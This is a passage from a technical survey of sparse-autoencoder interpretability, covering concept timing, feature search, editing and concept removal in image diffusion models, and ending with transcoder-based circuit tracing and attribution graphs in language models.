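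Some features represent actions. Painting a "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. A feature for hands on the face in distress gave a monkey paws on its face and gave a Minecraft character block arms, so the effect depends on the subject. Other features were active only in the corners or along the top edge of pictures, and their automatic labels were often misleading because a position has no particular appearance. Goodfire presents these edits as demonstrations and doesn't report how often they work.

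### When the layout appears

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, so studying it reveals little about the order in which concepts normally appear. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and final steps.

They labeled the features by location, using vision models to find and outline the objects in generated pictures. A feature received an object's name if its active patches matched the object's outline well enough. To predict a layout, they took the most active features at each patch and averaged the word vectors of their labels. A patch counted as part of the church, for example, if its average was close enough to the vector for "church". They then compared the predicted region with the church's outline in the finished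 picture.

Accuracy was measured by IoU, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Features from the middle block at the first step reached an average IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means each covers about 41% of the other. The match is rough, but at this point the model's estimate of the finished picture contains no recognizable objects. The features also come from partway through the network, so the information is present before the first step is complete. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

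A predictable layout can still be changed. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They also added style features, such as one for a cartoon look, across the whole picture.

| Part of the process | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | Works, but needs a strong edit | Changes the layout but not the style |
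| Next 40% | Fails, and can distort the picture | Works, and the layout stays the same |
| Last 20% | Only minor local changes | Only minor changes in texture |

In one attempt to move a book during the middle stage, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book, while the original book stayed where it was. The positions of the main objects seemed fixed, but the object at a given position could still change.

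The comparison of styles favors the middle stage, because Tinaz and colleagues first chose the style features there, partly by looking at the pictures, and then used labels to match them to features of the other stages. Poor matches could explain some of the failures. They also edited only the U-Net's middle block, and skip connections carry information around it. The late failures therefore show that edits to this block no longer move objects, but other edits might.

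### Which layers and noise levels hold which concepts

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram used SAEs to compare layers and noise levels in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added noise to real photographs, ran the model with an empty prompt and averaged each layer's vectors over all patches. Averaging loses the maps of where each feature is active in an image, but makes it easy to see which kinds of pictures activate the feature. At the narrowest layer, features grouped pets by pose and position. A later layer had features for particular breeds, and the layer after that responded more to textures such as grass.

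To measure this, they computed the standard deviation of the class numbers of the pictures that activated each feature most. This is a weak measure because the classes are numbered arbitrarily, so breeds 1 and 2 count as more alike than breeds 1 and 37 even if they look less alike. A separate test with small classifiers is more convincing. With little noise, a classifier using the later layer identified 89% of the pets' breeds, compared with 70% for the narrowest layer. The gap between the layers was much smaller for a dataset of broader categories, such as elephants and ships. Breeds were easiest to identify with very little noise, and broader categories with somewhat more.

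### One dictionary for the whole process

Training a separate SAE for each step, as Tinaz and colleagues do, makes it hard to follow a concept over time, because a feature in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the next. *TA-SAE* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work. Using a single SAE for all steps is also a problem, because activation vectors from noisy pictures and nearly finished ones have different distributions.

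Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, correct for this by rescaling and shifting each vector according to the timestep $t$ before the SAE encodes it:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network learns both functions. In the diffusion transformer PixArt, the features ranged from "near", "far" and "shadow" to Rococo architecture and an eagle's beak. Huang and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45 with TIDE and to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE. But the result depends on the layer. At the second-to-last block, the ordinary SAE did better, with an FID of 7.34 against 7.64 for TIDE.

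Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, used one dictionary for all 50 steps of SDXL and for the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. Because the features were shared, they could see activity related to a concept shift from down.2.1 to the middle and later blocks as the image formed. The shared SAE left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for separate SAEs trained on SDXL Turbo. This difference doesn't show that sharing improves reconstruction, because the results come from different models, one run for 50 steps and the other for a single step.

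Even when all steps share a dictionary, each step has its own set of coefficients. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) instead made each feature describe a patch's whole history. Their method, ReSAE, records a patch's activation vectors at six points in the process, predicts each vector from the previous one, and gives the SAE the first vector and the prediction errors. Suppose a signal has the values 0, 4, 4 and 4 at four points, and each value is predicted to equal the previous one. The errors are 4, 0 and 0, which shows that the signal appeared at the second point and persisted.

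On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReSAE explained 31% of the variance in these errors, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the unprocessed histories. It explained less of the variance in the activation vectors themselves, 47% compared with 58%. When Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at a known step, the few features that changed most were enough to identify that step. ReSAE therefore describes the picture's state somewhat less accurately but shows more clearly when something new enters it.

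### Finding a feature from a text query

Painting requires knowing which of the thousands of features to use. RIEBench finds them by comparing two finished pictures, and other methods rely on a written label for each feature. *D-Scope* searches for features by comparing a text query, such as "red dress", with the patches that activate each feature, so it needs neither the two pictures nor the labels.

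For every feature, the method collects 64 image patches on which the feature is highly active, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, turns each patch into a vector of length one. The average of these vectors, weighted by the feature's coefficients and rescaled to length one, is the feature's visual centroid:

$$v_i=\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij})\Big)$$

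Here $P_{ij}$ is the patch, $E(P_{ij})$ is its vector and $a_{ij}$ is the feature's coefficient for that patch. The search returns the feature whose centroid is closest in direction to the query's vector. The edit uses the feature's decoder direction, not its centroid.

A direct search can return a feature for the wrong part of the query. Suppose the vector for "red dress" is $(0.6,0.8)$, where the first number stands for red and the second for dress. A feature for dresses, at $(0,1)$, scores 0.8, and a feature for red, at $(1,0)$, scores 0.6. Contrastive search first subtracts the vector for "dress", which leaves $(0.6,-0.2)$, or about $(0.95,-0.32)$ after rescaling to length 1. The red feature now scores 0.95 and the dress feature −0.32.

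To apply the feature, the method outlines the dress in the original picture and adds the decoder direction at the patches inside the outline at every denoising step:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation vector of patch $p$ at step $t$, $\hat u$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of activation vectors at step $t$. A strength $\rho$ of 0.15 therefore adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation vector. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same.

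The experiments used 150 SAEs, covering two one-step diffusion transformers, five layers, three activation rules and five ways of preparing the data. Accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee a useful dictionary. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features, and only about 0.5% of the features sampled were active in enough pictures for the search to include them.

The steering test covered 100 changes, such as a new color, material or texture, in ten settings each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The score was the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and the outlined region. The main comparison was with a dense method that generates a second picture from a prompt describing the desired result, then steers along the whole difference between the two pictures' activations. The table shows results for SANA-Sprint, one of the two generators, with the dictionary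 that gave the largest gain.

| Method | Gain in the region | Change outside it (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| New picture from the changed prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 |
| Dense method | 0.039 | 0.147 |
| One feature, contrastive search | 0.033 | 0.166 |

The single feature achieved 86% of the dense method's gain without access to the second picture. The best result was also 86% on the slower model SANA, and 78% on the other one-step generator, Nitro-1-PixArt. The averages over 15 dictionaries were 79% for SANA-Sprint, 82% for SANA and 69% for Nitro-1-PixArt. Contrastive search gave larger gains than direct search with every dictionary, but it didn't consistently do less damage outside the region.

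These are best-case figures because the researchers tried several strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest score. Someone who has to choose a strength in advance would probably get smaller gains. The dense method had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is fairer than the gains alone. SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the results, so an error in how it represents a concept could affect the selection and the scores. Steering a randomly chosen feature and picking its best strength in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from trying several strengths.

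The strength $\rho$ also affects the rest of the picture. In one example, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain in the region but nearly doubled the change outside it. As with text, the patches that activate a feature show what it detects, which isn't always what its decoder direction produces.

### Comparing real and generated pictures

SAEs can also reveal which concepts a generator produces too rarely or too often. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) attaches an SAE to the vision model DINOv2 instead of to a generator. The SAE has 32,000 features, and its training restricts the decoder directions to weighted averages of real activation vectors, so the features depend less on the random starting point.

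They took 10,000 real pictures with captions and had four generators make new pictures from the same captions. The generators were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all of them several years old by now. For each feature $k$, they compared the average coefficient in the generated pictures, $\bar g_k$, with the average in the real ones, $\bar r_k$:

$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar g_k-\bar r_k)}}$$

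Equal averages give a $\delta_k$ of 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if $\delta_k$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Either label requires the averages to differ by at least about 2.2. For example, a feature that averages 1 in real pictures and 4 in generated ones has a $\delta_k$ of 0.95. An average can rise because a concept appears more often or more strongly. Shadows under animals were exaggerated in all four models, and the examples show shadows that are almost solid black.

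The models suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, and exaggerated others such as palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Some gaps appeared in only one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew correctly. The $\delta_k$ values of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show the largest differences, which suggests that scarce training examples are part of the cause.

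Captions are another possible cause. A photograph usually contains things its caption doesn't mention, and a generator given only the caption has to fill them in. Bohacek and colleagues found that vague captions explained some of the largest differences between individual pictures, though in other cases the caption named the concept and the generator still left it out. A small difference isn't always a good sign, because some of the closest matches appeared to be copies of pictures the model had memorized in training.

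The method can find only concepts that DINOv2 and its SAE represent. Because it examines only finished images, it can't show whether a generator lacks an internal feature for a missing concept or has one that the prompt doesn't activate.

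## Changing or removing one concept while the rest of the image stays the same

An edit is selective if it makes the intended change and little else. Making a woman in a picture laugh should leave her face recognizable and her clothes and surroundings unchanged. Removing the concept of horses from an image generator should leave it able to draw zebras. Selectivity depends on both the wanted change and the unwanted ones, because an edit that does nothing also leaves everything else intact.

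### How to measure selectivity

For a single edit, researchers usually measure the unwanted change with the perceptual distance LPIPS and the wanted change by how much better the new picture matches a description of the goal. LPIPS also counts the wanted change, so a broad grin scores worse than a faint smile unless researchers measure only outside the edited region, as in *D-Scope*. The match with the description can improve even if the edit changes who is in the picture, since a different woman laughing fits "a woman laughing" just as well.

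Researchers use classifiers to test whether a generator has completely lost a concept. They request images of the removed concept and count how often the classifier fails to find it, then request other concepts and count how often the classifier still recognizes them. These counts can miss damage to the images. If a request for a horse produces a gray blob, the removal counts as successful, and a badly distorted dog may still be classified as a dog.

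The classifier may also miss a concept that nobody has removed. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) prompted the unedited one-step generator SDXL Turbo for pictures in the style of Van Gogh, and their classifier did not detect the style in 58% of them. They also used FID to compare each edited model's pictures of unrelated things with the unedited model's. An older method, ESD, had by far the best FID in the one-step test, but only because it had hardly changed the model. Its average removal rate was 17.2%, compared with 17.8% for the unedited model.

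### Editing one word of the prompt

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) change the text vectors that enter the generator without modifying the generator. They trained an SAE on the output of T5, a text encoder that both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use, for 12 million prompts and captions. The SAE has 65,536 features, with about 300 active per token.

To find the features for laughing, SAEdit compares the prompts "a woman" and "a woman laughing". T5 mixes information between tokens, so the laughter may show up on any of them. The method therefore takes each feature's highest coefficient across all the tokens of a prompt. With $s_i$ for the first prompt and $u_i$ for the second, it computes the ratio

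$$R_i=\frac{u_i}{s_i+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It divides all the ratios by the largest one and keeps the features above a threshold $\rho$. The edit direction contains the second prompt's coefficients for these features and zero for all others. The table shows an example with four features, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

| Feature | "a woman" | "a woman laughing" | Ratio | Divided by the largest | Edit direction |
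|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 7.9 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Adult | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Smile | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Laughter | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The ratio favors features absent from the first prompt. If the laughter feature had started at 0 instead of 0.1, its ratio would be 20. The smile feature would then fall to 0.4 and drop out, even though its coefficient rises the most.

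An edit based on a single pair of prompts is therefore unreliable. Kamenetsky and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs for each edit, such as "man on the beach" and "happy man on the beach", and computed a direction from each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits all 100. Features that recur across the pairs contribute most to this direction.

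To apply the edit, SAEdit changes the vector $e$ of a single token:

$$e'=\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(e)+\omega\,d_{\text{edit}}\big)$$

Here Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and $\omega$ is the strength. With the direction from the table and a strength of 0.5, a smile coefficient of 0.4 rises to 2.4 and a laughter coefficient of 0.1 rises to 1.1. If the prompt mentions a woman and a man, editing the token "woman" makes only her laugh. In one set of examples, the researchers increased the woman's laughter and the man's age independently of each other.

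The paper states that a strength of zero recovers the original vector, but this is only approximately true. The formula replaces the token's vector with a reconstruction, so it loses the reconstruction error even when the edit is zero. Adding the error back would avoid this.

The strength also rises during the denoising process. The layout of a picture forms early, as Tinaz and colleagues found, so a strong edit at the start could rearrange the whole scene. At step $t$, SAEdit uses the strength

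$$\omega_t=\min\big(e^{t\omega}-1,\;15\,\omega\big)$$

If $t$ counts steps from the start and $\omega$ is 0.2, the strength is 0.22 at the first step, 1.72 at the fifth, and at its limit of 3 by the seventh. In one example, the edit was meant to make a woman look angry. A direction from one pair of prompts was too weak, while a direction from 100 pairs produced clear anger but also changed her hair color, necklace and dress. Adding the schedule preserved these details.

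### How SAEdit compares with other editors

Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 edits on 63 pictures of people, each at three to five strengths. SAEdit achieved a better balance between LPIPS, which measures how much the image changed, and the match with the text than the other editors, including Concept Sliders, which needs separate training for every edit. People then compared SAEdit's results on Flux with those of four alternatives at three strengths of each edit. The table shows how often they preferred SAEdit.

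| Alternative | Preserving the image | Making the edit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Kontext, varying the guidance strength | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, varying the instruction | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept Sliders | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |

There were 390 responses, or about 100 per alternative if evenly divided, so the preferences of 59% and 60% are barely distinguishable from chance. The overall preferences are much clearer. Flux Kontext, which edits images from written instructions, was at a disadvantage because it has no built-in control for edit strength.

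The test also left out some difficult cases, since it gave beards and bald heads only to men. When the researchers tried to give a woman a beard, she turned into a man, and making a dog green turned it into a cartoon. They suspect that the SAE can't fully separate concepts that the generator links.

The same directions worked in Stable Diffusion 3.5 without further training. SAEdit could also change the season in a scene or the shape of an object, and edit real photographs after another method had recovered a starting noise for them. The only evidence for these uses is example pictures.

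### Editing an image's embedding

Some generators can draw a picture from a CLIP image embedding, a single vector that summarizes a whole image. A 2024 prototype used one of these generators, Kandinsky 2.2, to edit pictures without a prompt. Its SAE had 81,920 features and was trained on 5 million CLIP image embeddings. An image could have hundreds of active features, many of them for nuances of the same subject, so the prototype grouped features with similar decoder directions and let users adjust each group as one concept.

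Lowering the features for an animal shrank the animal until it disappeared, and lowering those for fog thinned the fog. But the generator drew a new picture from each edited vector, so the background could change too. Editing only one part of a picture is also harder with a single vector for the whole image than with a vector for each patch or word.

Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, edit CLIP image embeddings for searching rather than for drawing. A picture usually contains more than its caption mentions, which makes the two harder to match. TEVI uses the caption to decide which of the picture's features to keep:

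$$x'=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i m_i\,f_i\,d_i$$

A small network computes each $m_i$, a number between 0 and 1, from the caption. Suppose a picture has a coefficient of 5 for a person and 4 for a keyboard. For the caption "a person", the network might output 0.9 for the person and 0.1 for the keyboard, and multiplying by these values changes the coefficients to 4.5 and 0.4. Training moves the edited embedding closer to the picture's own caption and further from other captions.

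On artificial pictures of digits, the edited embeddings kept the properties in the caption, such as color or thickness, and lost nearly all information about the others. A similar network that edited the embedding directly, without an SAE, had almost no such effect. Mahajan and colleagues then took real photographs whose captions named two objects and edited each embedding for one object at a time. The result was closer to the chosen object in 79.4% of cases with the SAE and 55.6% without it (chance is 50%). In one search with a picture of a person at a keyboard, all of the top six results still showed a person after the edit, but the number with keyboards fell from three to one.

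The SAE's better selectivity hardly improved ordinary searches. On a set of photographs with long captions, the standard CLIP model ranked the right caption first 20.4% of the time, compared with 24.5% for TEVI and 24.3% for the version without an SAE. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the difference between the last two may be small because captions are noisy and concepts are hard to separate in real pictures. The SAE therefore helps most clearly when someone wants to discard a particular concept.

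### Removing a concept with SAeUron

Removal is a harder test than editing because it has to work for every prompt. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) attaches SAEs to two blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for styles and one for objects. Each SAE has 20,480 features and was trained on all 50 denoising steps.

SAeUron finds a concept's features by comparing each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with and without the concept. RIEBench makes the same comparison for a pair of pictures, but SAeUron repeats it at every step. It selects only the highest-scoring features, which left one feature per step for each style and an average of about two for each object.

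While the generator runs, SAeUron changes the coefficient of each selected feature wherever it is above its average:

$$f_i\;\rightarrow\;\gamma\,\mu_i\,f_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average coefficient in pictures with the concept, and $\gamma$ is a negative number. If $\mu_i$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −1, a coefficient of 3 becomes −6. Like the strong negative edits of Surkov and colleagues, the negative coefficient pushes the picture away from the concept instead of just leaving it out. A $\gamma$ of −1 was enough for styles, but many objects needed a more negative value. For cats, Cywiński and Deja used −30, which would turn the same coefficient into −180.

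They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, which combines 50 styles with 20 objects. The table shows how often the classifier failed to find the removed concept and how often it recognized the others.

| Measure | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Removed concept not found | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Others of the same kind recognized | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Concepts of the other kind recognized | 98.1% | 76.8% |

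SAeUron had the best average score of ten methods for removing styles. For removing objects, it came second to SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights. Removing an object often damaged the style too, and the classifier recognized the style in only 77% of the pictures.

How well removal works also depends on what the SAE has learned. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, removal succeeded 99.8% of the time for those styles but 51% for the others.

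Style removal held up well against prompts designed to bring a removed concept back, but object removal appeared to weaken considerably. Cywiński and Deja attribute much of this apparent weakening to the classifier, which must assign an object label even when the picture contains no object, and may pick the removed one by chance. The similarity between the pictures and the object's name barely changed.

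### Damage that accuracy scores miss

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check pictures for visible artifacts, such as gray patches, after object removal. It detected them in 57% of the pictures made with SAeUron, compared with 2% of those made without any removal. The likely cause is SAeUron's large negative coefficients. The original activation vectors typically had a length of around 100, but some edited ones reached 1,000, far outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Weaker edits caused less damage but often left part of the object.

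The automatic check probably undercounted the images with artifacts. It detected artifacts in 39.5% of a sample of images from SAEmnesia, a later version of SAeUron, while a majority of human judges saw them in 90.7%.

Cassano and colleagues propose using the features only to find the object. Their method marks the patches where the object's features are above average, widens the marked area by one patch, and replaces each marked patch's activation vector with one from a random unmarked patch in the same picture. The table compares this method with how SAeUron removes objects.

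| Measure | SAeUron | Replacing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Removed object not found | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Other objects recognized | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Styles recognized | 74.1% | 86.6% |
| Pictures with artifacts | 57.0% | 16.3% |

The pictures were much cleaner and kept their style better, though the generator lost a little more of its ability to draw other objects. Artifacts fell from 98% to 4% for birds but only from 57% to 53% for dogs. Without the extra ring of patches, removal succeeded only 49% of the time, which suggests that the patches around the active ones carry enough information to restore the object. Replacement didn't consistently make removal more robust against prompts designed to defeat it.

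As Arad and colleagues found in language models, a feature that detects a concept well isn't necessarily a good means of controlling it.

### Building the removal into the model

An SAE that runs alongside the generator slows it down, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove the SAE. Xiahou and colleagues instead use an SAE to calculate the output one block should produce without the concept, then train the block to produce that output. Their method, ConceptACP, needs no SAE after this training.

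ConceptACP uses the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on four blocks of SDXL Turbo. It scores the features in much the same way as SAeUron, chooses the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and keeps every feature in that block with at least 20% of the highest score. It multiplies the top feature's coefficient by a negative number $a$, and scales $a$ down for the other kept features in proportion to their scores. If three features score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 and $a$ is −8, the method multiplies the first two coefficients by −8 and −4 and leaves the third unchanged.

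The block then learns from a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The first term pulls the block's output towards the corrected version on prompts with the concept, and the second keeps it close to the original on other prompts. *PEAK* (2026) similarly uses SAE features to guide changes to a model's weights while limiting changes to the other features.

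The table shows how often the classifier failed to find the concept with one denoising step and with four.

| Concept | Untouched model | SAeUron | ConceptACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7% / 12% | 14% / 25% | 94% / 98% |
| Van Gogh's style | 58% / 8% | 77% / 29% | 96% / 62% |
| Churches | 2% / 1% | 50% / 20% | 84% / 70% |
| Parachutes | 2% / 2% | 34% / 18% | 46% / 46% |

ConceptACP removed far more than SAeUron, with a similar effect on unrelated pictures. But SAeUron was originally built for a different generator, so Xiahou and colleagues had to adapt it. When they tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed the concepts 97% of the time but severely damaged unrelated pictures, with an FID of 267, compared with 82 for ConceptACP. Their version of SAeUron was too strong on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and too weak on the other generator, so part of the difference between the methods may come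 from how they set its strength.

ConceptACP's edits weren't fully selective either. Removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person, perhaps because the method suppresses features without specifying what should replace them. Pieces of fabric often remained after it removed a parachute. It resisted prompts designed to restore a removed concept better than most of the methods tested, but not as well as one that prunes individual neurons.

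### Concepts that share features

Two concepts may share features, so suppressing one concept weakens the other. Lei and Yao found that suppressing the features for a horse or a motorcycle could shift the image towards a related concept, such as a person. Styles were harder to isolate than objects because they were spread over more features.

Methods other than SAEs have the same problem. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that using them to remove horses can damage donkeys and zebras, and that the damage grows with the strength of the removal and with how closely the concepts are connected. The connection need not come from the text encoder. The paper found that nine out of ten concepts overlapped with others in SDXL's CLIP text embeddings, but it found no measurable overlap for five concepts in Flux's T5 encoder. This fits the suspicion that the generator, rather than the text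 vectors, turned SAEdit's bearded woman into a man.

Shared features force a compromise between fully removing one concept and leaving others unchanged. For example, suppose the three numbers in a vector stand for a four-legged body, horse-specific details and stripes. A horse is $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and a zebra is $(0.8,0,0.6)$. Removing everything along the horse's direction changes the zebra to about $(0.29,-0.38,0.6)$, which greatly reduces its four-legged body number. Removing only the horse-specific number leaves the zebra unchanged, but turns the horse into $(0.8,0,0)$, which still represents a four-legged animal.

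*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) follows the second approach without an SAE. It compares the concept to be removed with others that should remain, and avoids removing the structure they share. This worked best for concepts with a clearly separate part. There was still a trade-off between removing a concept completely and preserving others closely connected to it.

Removing a style can also suppress its usual subject, because the two often appear together. Suppose a brushstroke feature accounts for 10% of the activity in pictures in Van Gogh's style and none in other pictures, while a night-sky feature accounts for 8% in the Van Gogh-style pictures and 1% in the others. Their scores are 0.10 and 0.07, so ConceptACP's 20% threshold would select both, and removing the style would also suppress night skies. If the other pictures show the same scenes in different styles, the night-sky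 feature accounts for 8% in both groups and scores zero.

Xiahou and colleagues pair their prompts in this way for styles and nudity. UnlearnCanvas also shows every object in every style, which may partly explain why SAeUron needs only one feature per style. But careful pairing can't separate a style from its subject if a single feature represents both. Even with paired prompts, removing Van Gogh's style with ConceptACP sometimes changed the main subject of pictures generated in one step. Xiahou and colleagues recommend a weaker edit for styles.

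Removing several concepts at once can do more damage than removing one. ConceptACP removed nudity and Van Gogh's style together about as well as separately, because their features were in different blocks. The features for churches and parachutes were in the same block, and removing both concepts lowered the success rate for churches from 80% to 64%.

Another approach trains the dictionary to separate concepts. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to tie each concept to one feature. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) allows several features per concept but trains the dictionary so that different concepts have different patterns of activity.

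## Tracing an output through several layers of features

With an SAE at one layer, attribution can estimate how much a token contributes to a feature and how much the feature contributes to the output, but it doesn't show the steps in between. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An SAE near the end of the model might have a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and attribution might trace it back to the token "Dallas". The model could have formed a representation of Texas from "Dallas" and used it to produce the capital, or it could have produced "Austin" because the two names often occur together in its training data. To tell these apart, researchers need features at several layers and an estimate of how much the features at each layer contribute to those at the next.

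### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues mapped such connections in Pythia-70M with SAEs alone. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each feature at each token position is a node in their map, as is each reconstruction error. They estimated each node's effect on the output and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They made a similar estimate for each connection between two nodes. The result is a sparse feature circuit, a small network of features that accounts for one behavior.

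Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to be singular, although a plural noun is closer. To find out how much of this behavior a circuit $C$ explains, they set all nodes outside it to their averages and computed

$$\text{share explained}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 3 for the circuit and 0 for $\varnothing$, the circuit explains 75% of the preference.

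Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the preference, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison somewhat favors feature circuits, because an error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

Smaller circuits are easier to read but explain less. Marks and colleagues labeled every feature in an 86-node circuit for sentences like the one about the athlete. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb, and some promote a matching verb form. This circuit explained only 21% of the preference.

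An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions from texts in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the combination of gender and profession it classified worst rose from 24% to 76%, and to 89% after some retraining. The method did not require collecting texts in which gender didn't predict profession.

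### Why transcoders replace SAEs

Two SAE features at different layers usually have at least one MLP between them, and the effect of one feature on the other through an MLP depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. An experiment on that prompt alone can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to activate it.

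Their solution is to replace the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads the vector that enters the MLP and predicts the vector that comes out:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which writes to it. If feature $i$ belongs to an earlier layer than feature $j$, its direct contribution to the score of feature $j$ at the same token is

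$$f_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The coefficient $f_i$ depends on the prompt, but the product of the decoder direction $d_i$ and the encoder direction $e_j$ is the same for every prompt. If the product is 0.5, a coefficient of 4 contributes 2 and a coefficient of 1 contributes 0.5. If the product is negative, the earlier feature suppresses the later one.

Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched SAEs or did slightly better at balancing accuracy and sparsity.

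Researchers mostly trace one prompt at a time. The fixed products could in principle give a map of the whole model that holds for every prompt, but two features that never occur together can have a large product by accident, and a large dictionary has many such pairs.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this method, developed at Anthropic. The first step is to train cross-layer transcoders for every MLP in the model. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model.

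Replacing every MLP with transcoders gives a rough copy of the model. For the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the copy's output match the original's exactly on that prompt. They add each reconstruction error back as a constant and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The divisors rescale a vector before each part of a layer uses it. With these changes, the score of every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

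These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's coefficient and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention. One backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources.

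Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has three sources. A Texas feature with a coefficient of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature for naming capitals with a coefficient of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. An error node contributes 0.5, so the total score is 4. The error node has no incoming edges because the transcoders don't explain what produced it, so any path traced back to it ends there.

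A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into each target into shares, which here are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. If the token "Dallas" supplies 80% of the Texas feature's input, its influence through that feature is $0.8\times0.5$, or 40%. With all the shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

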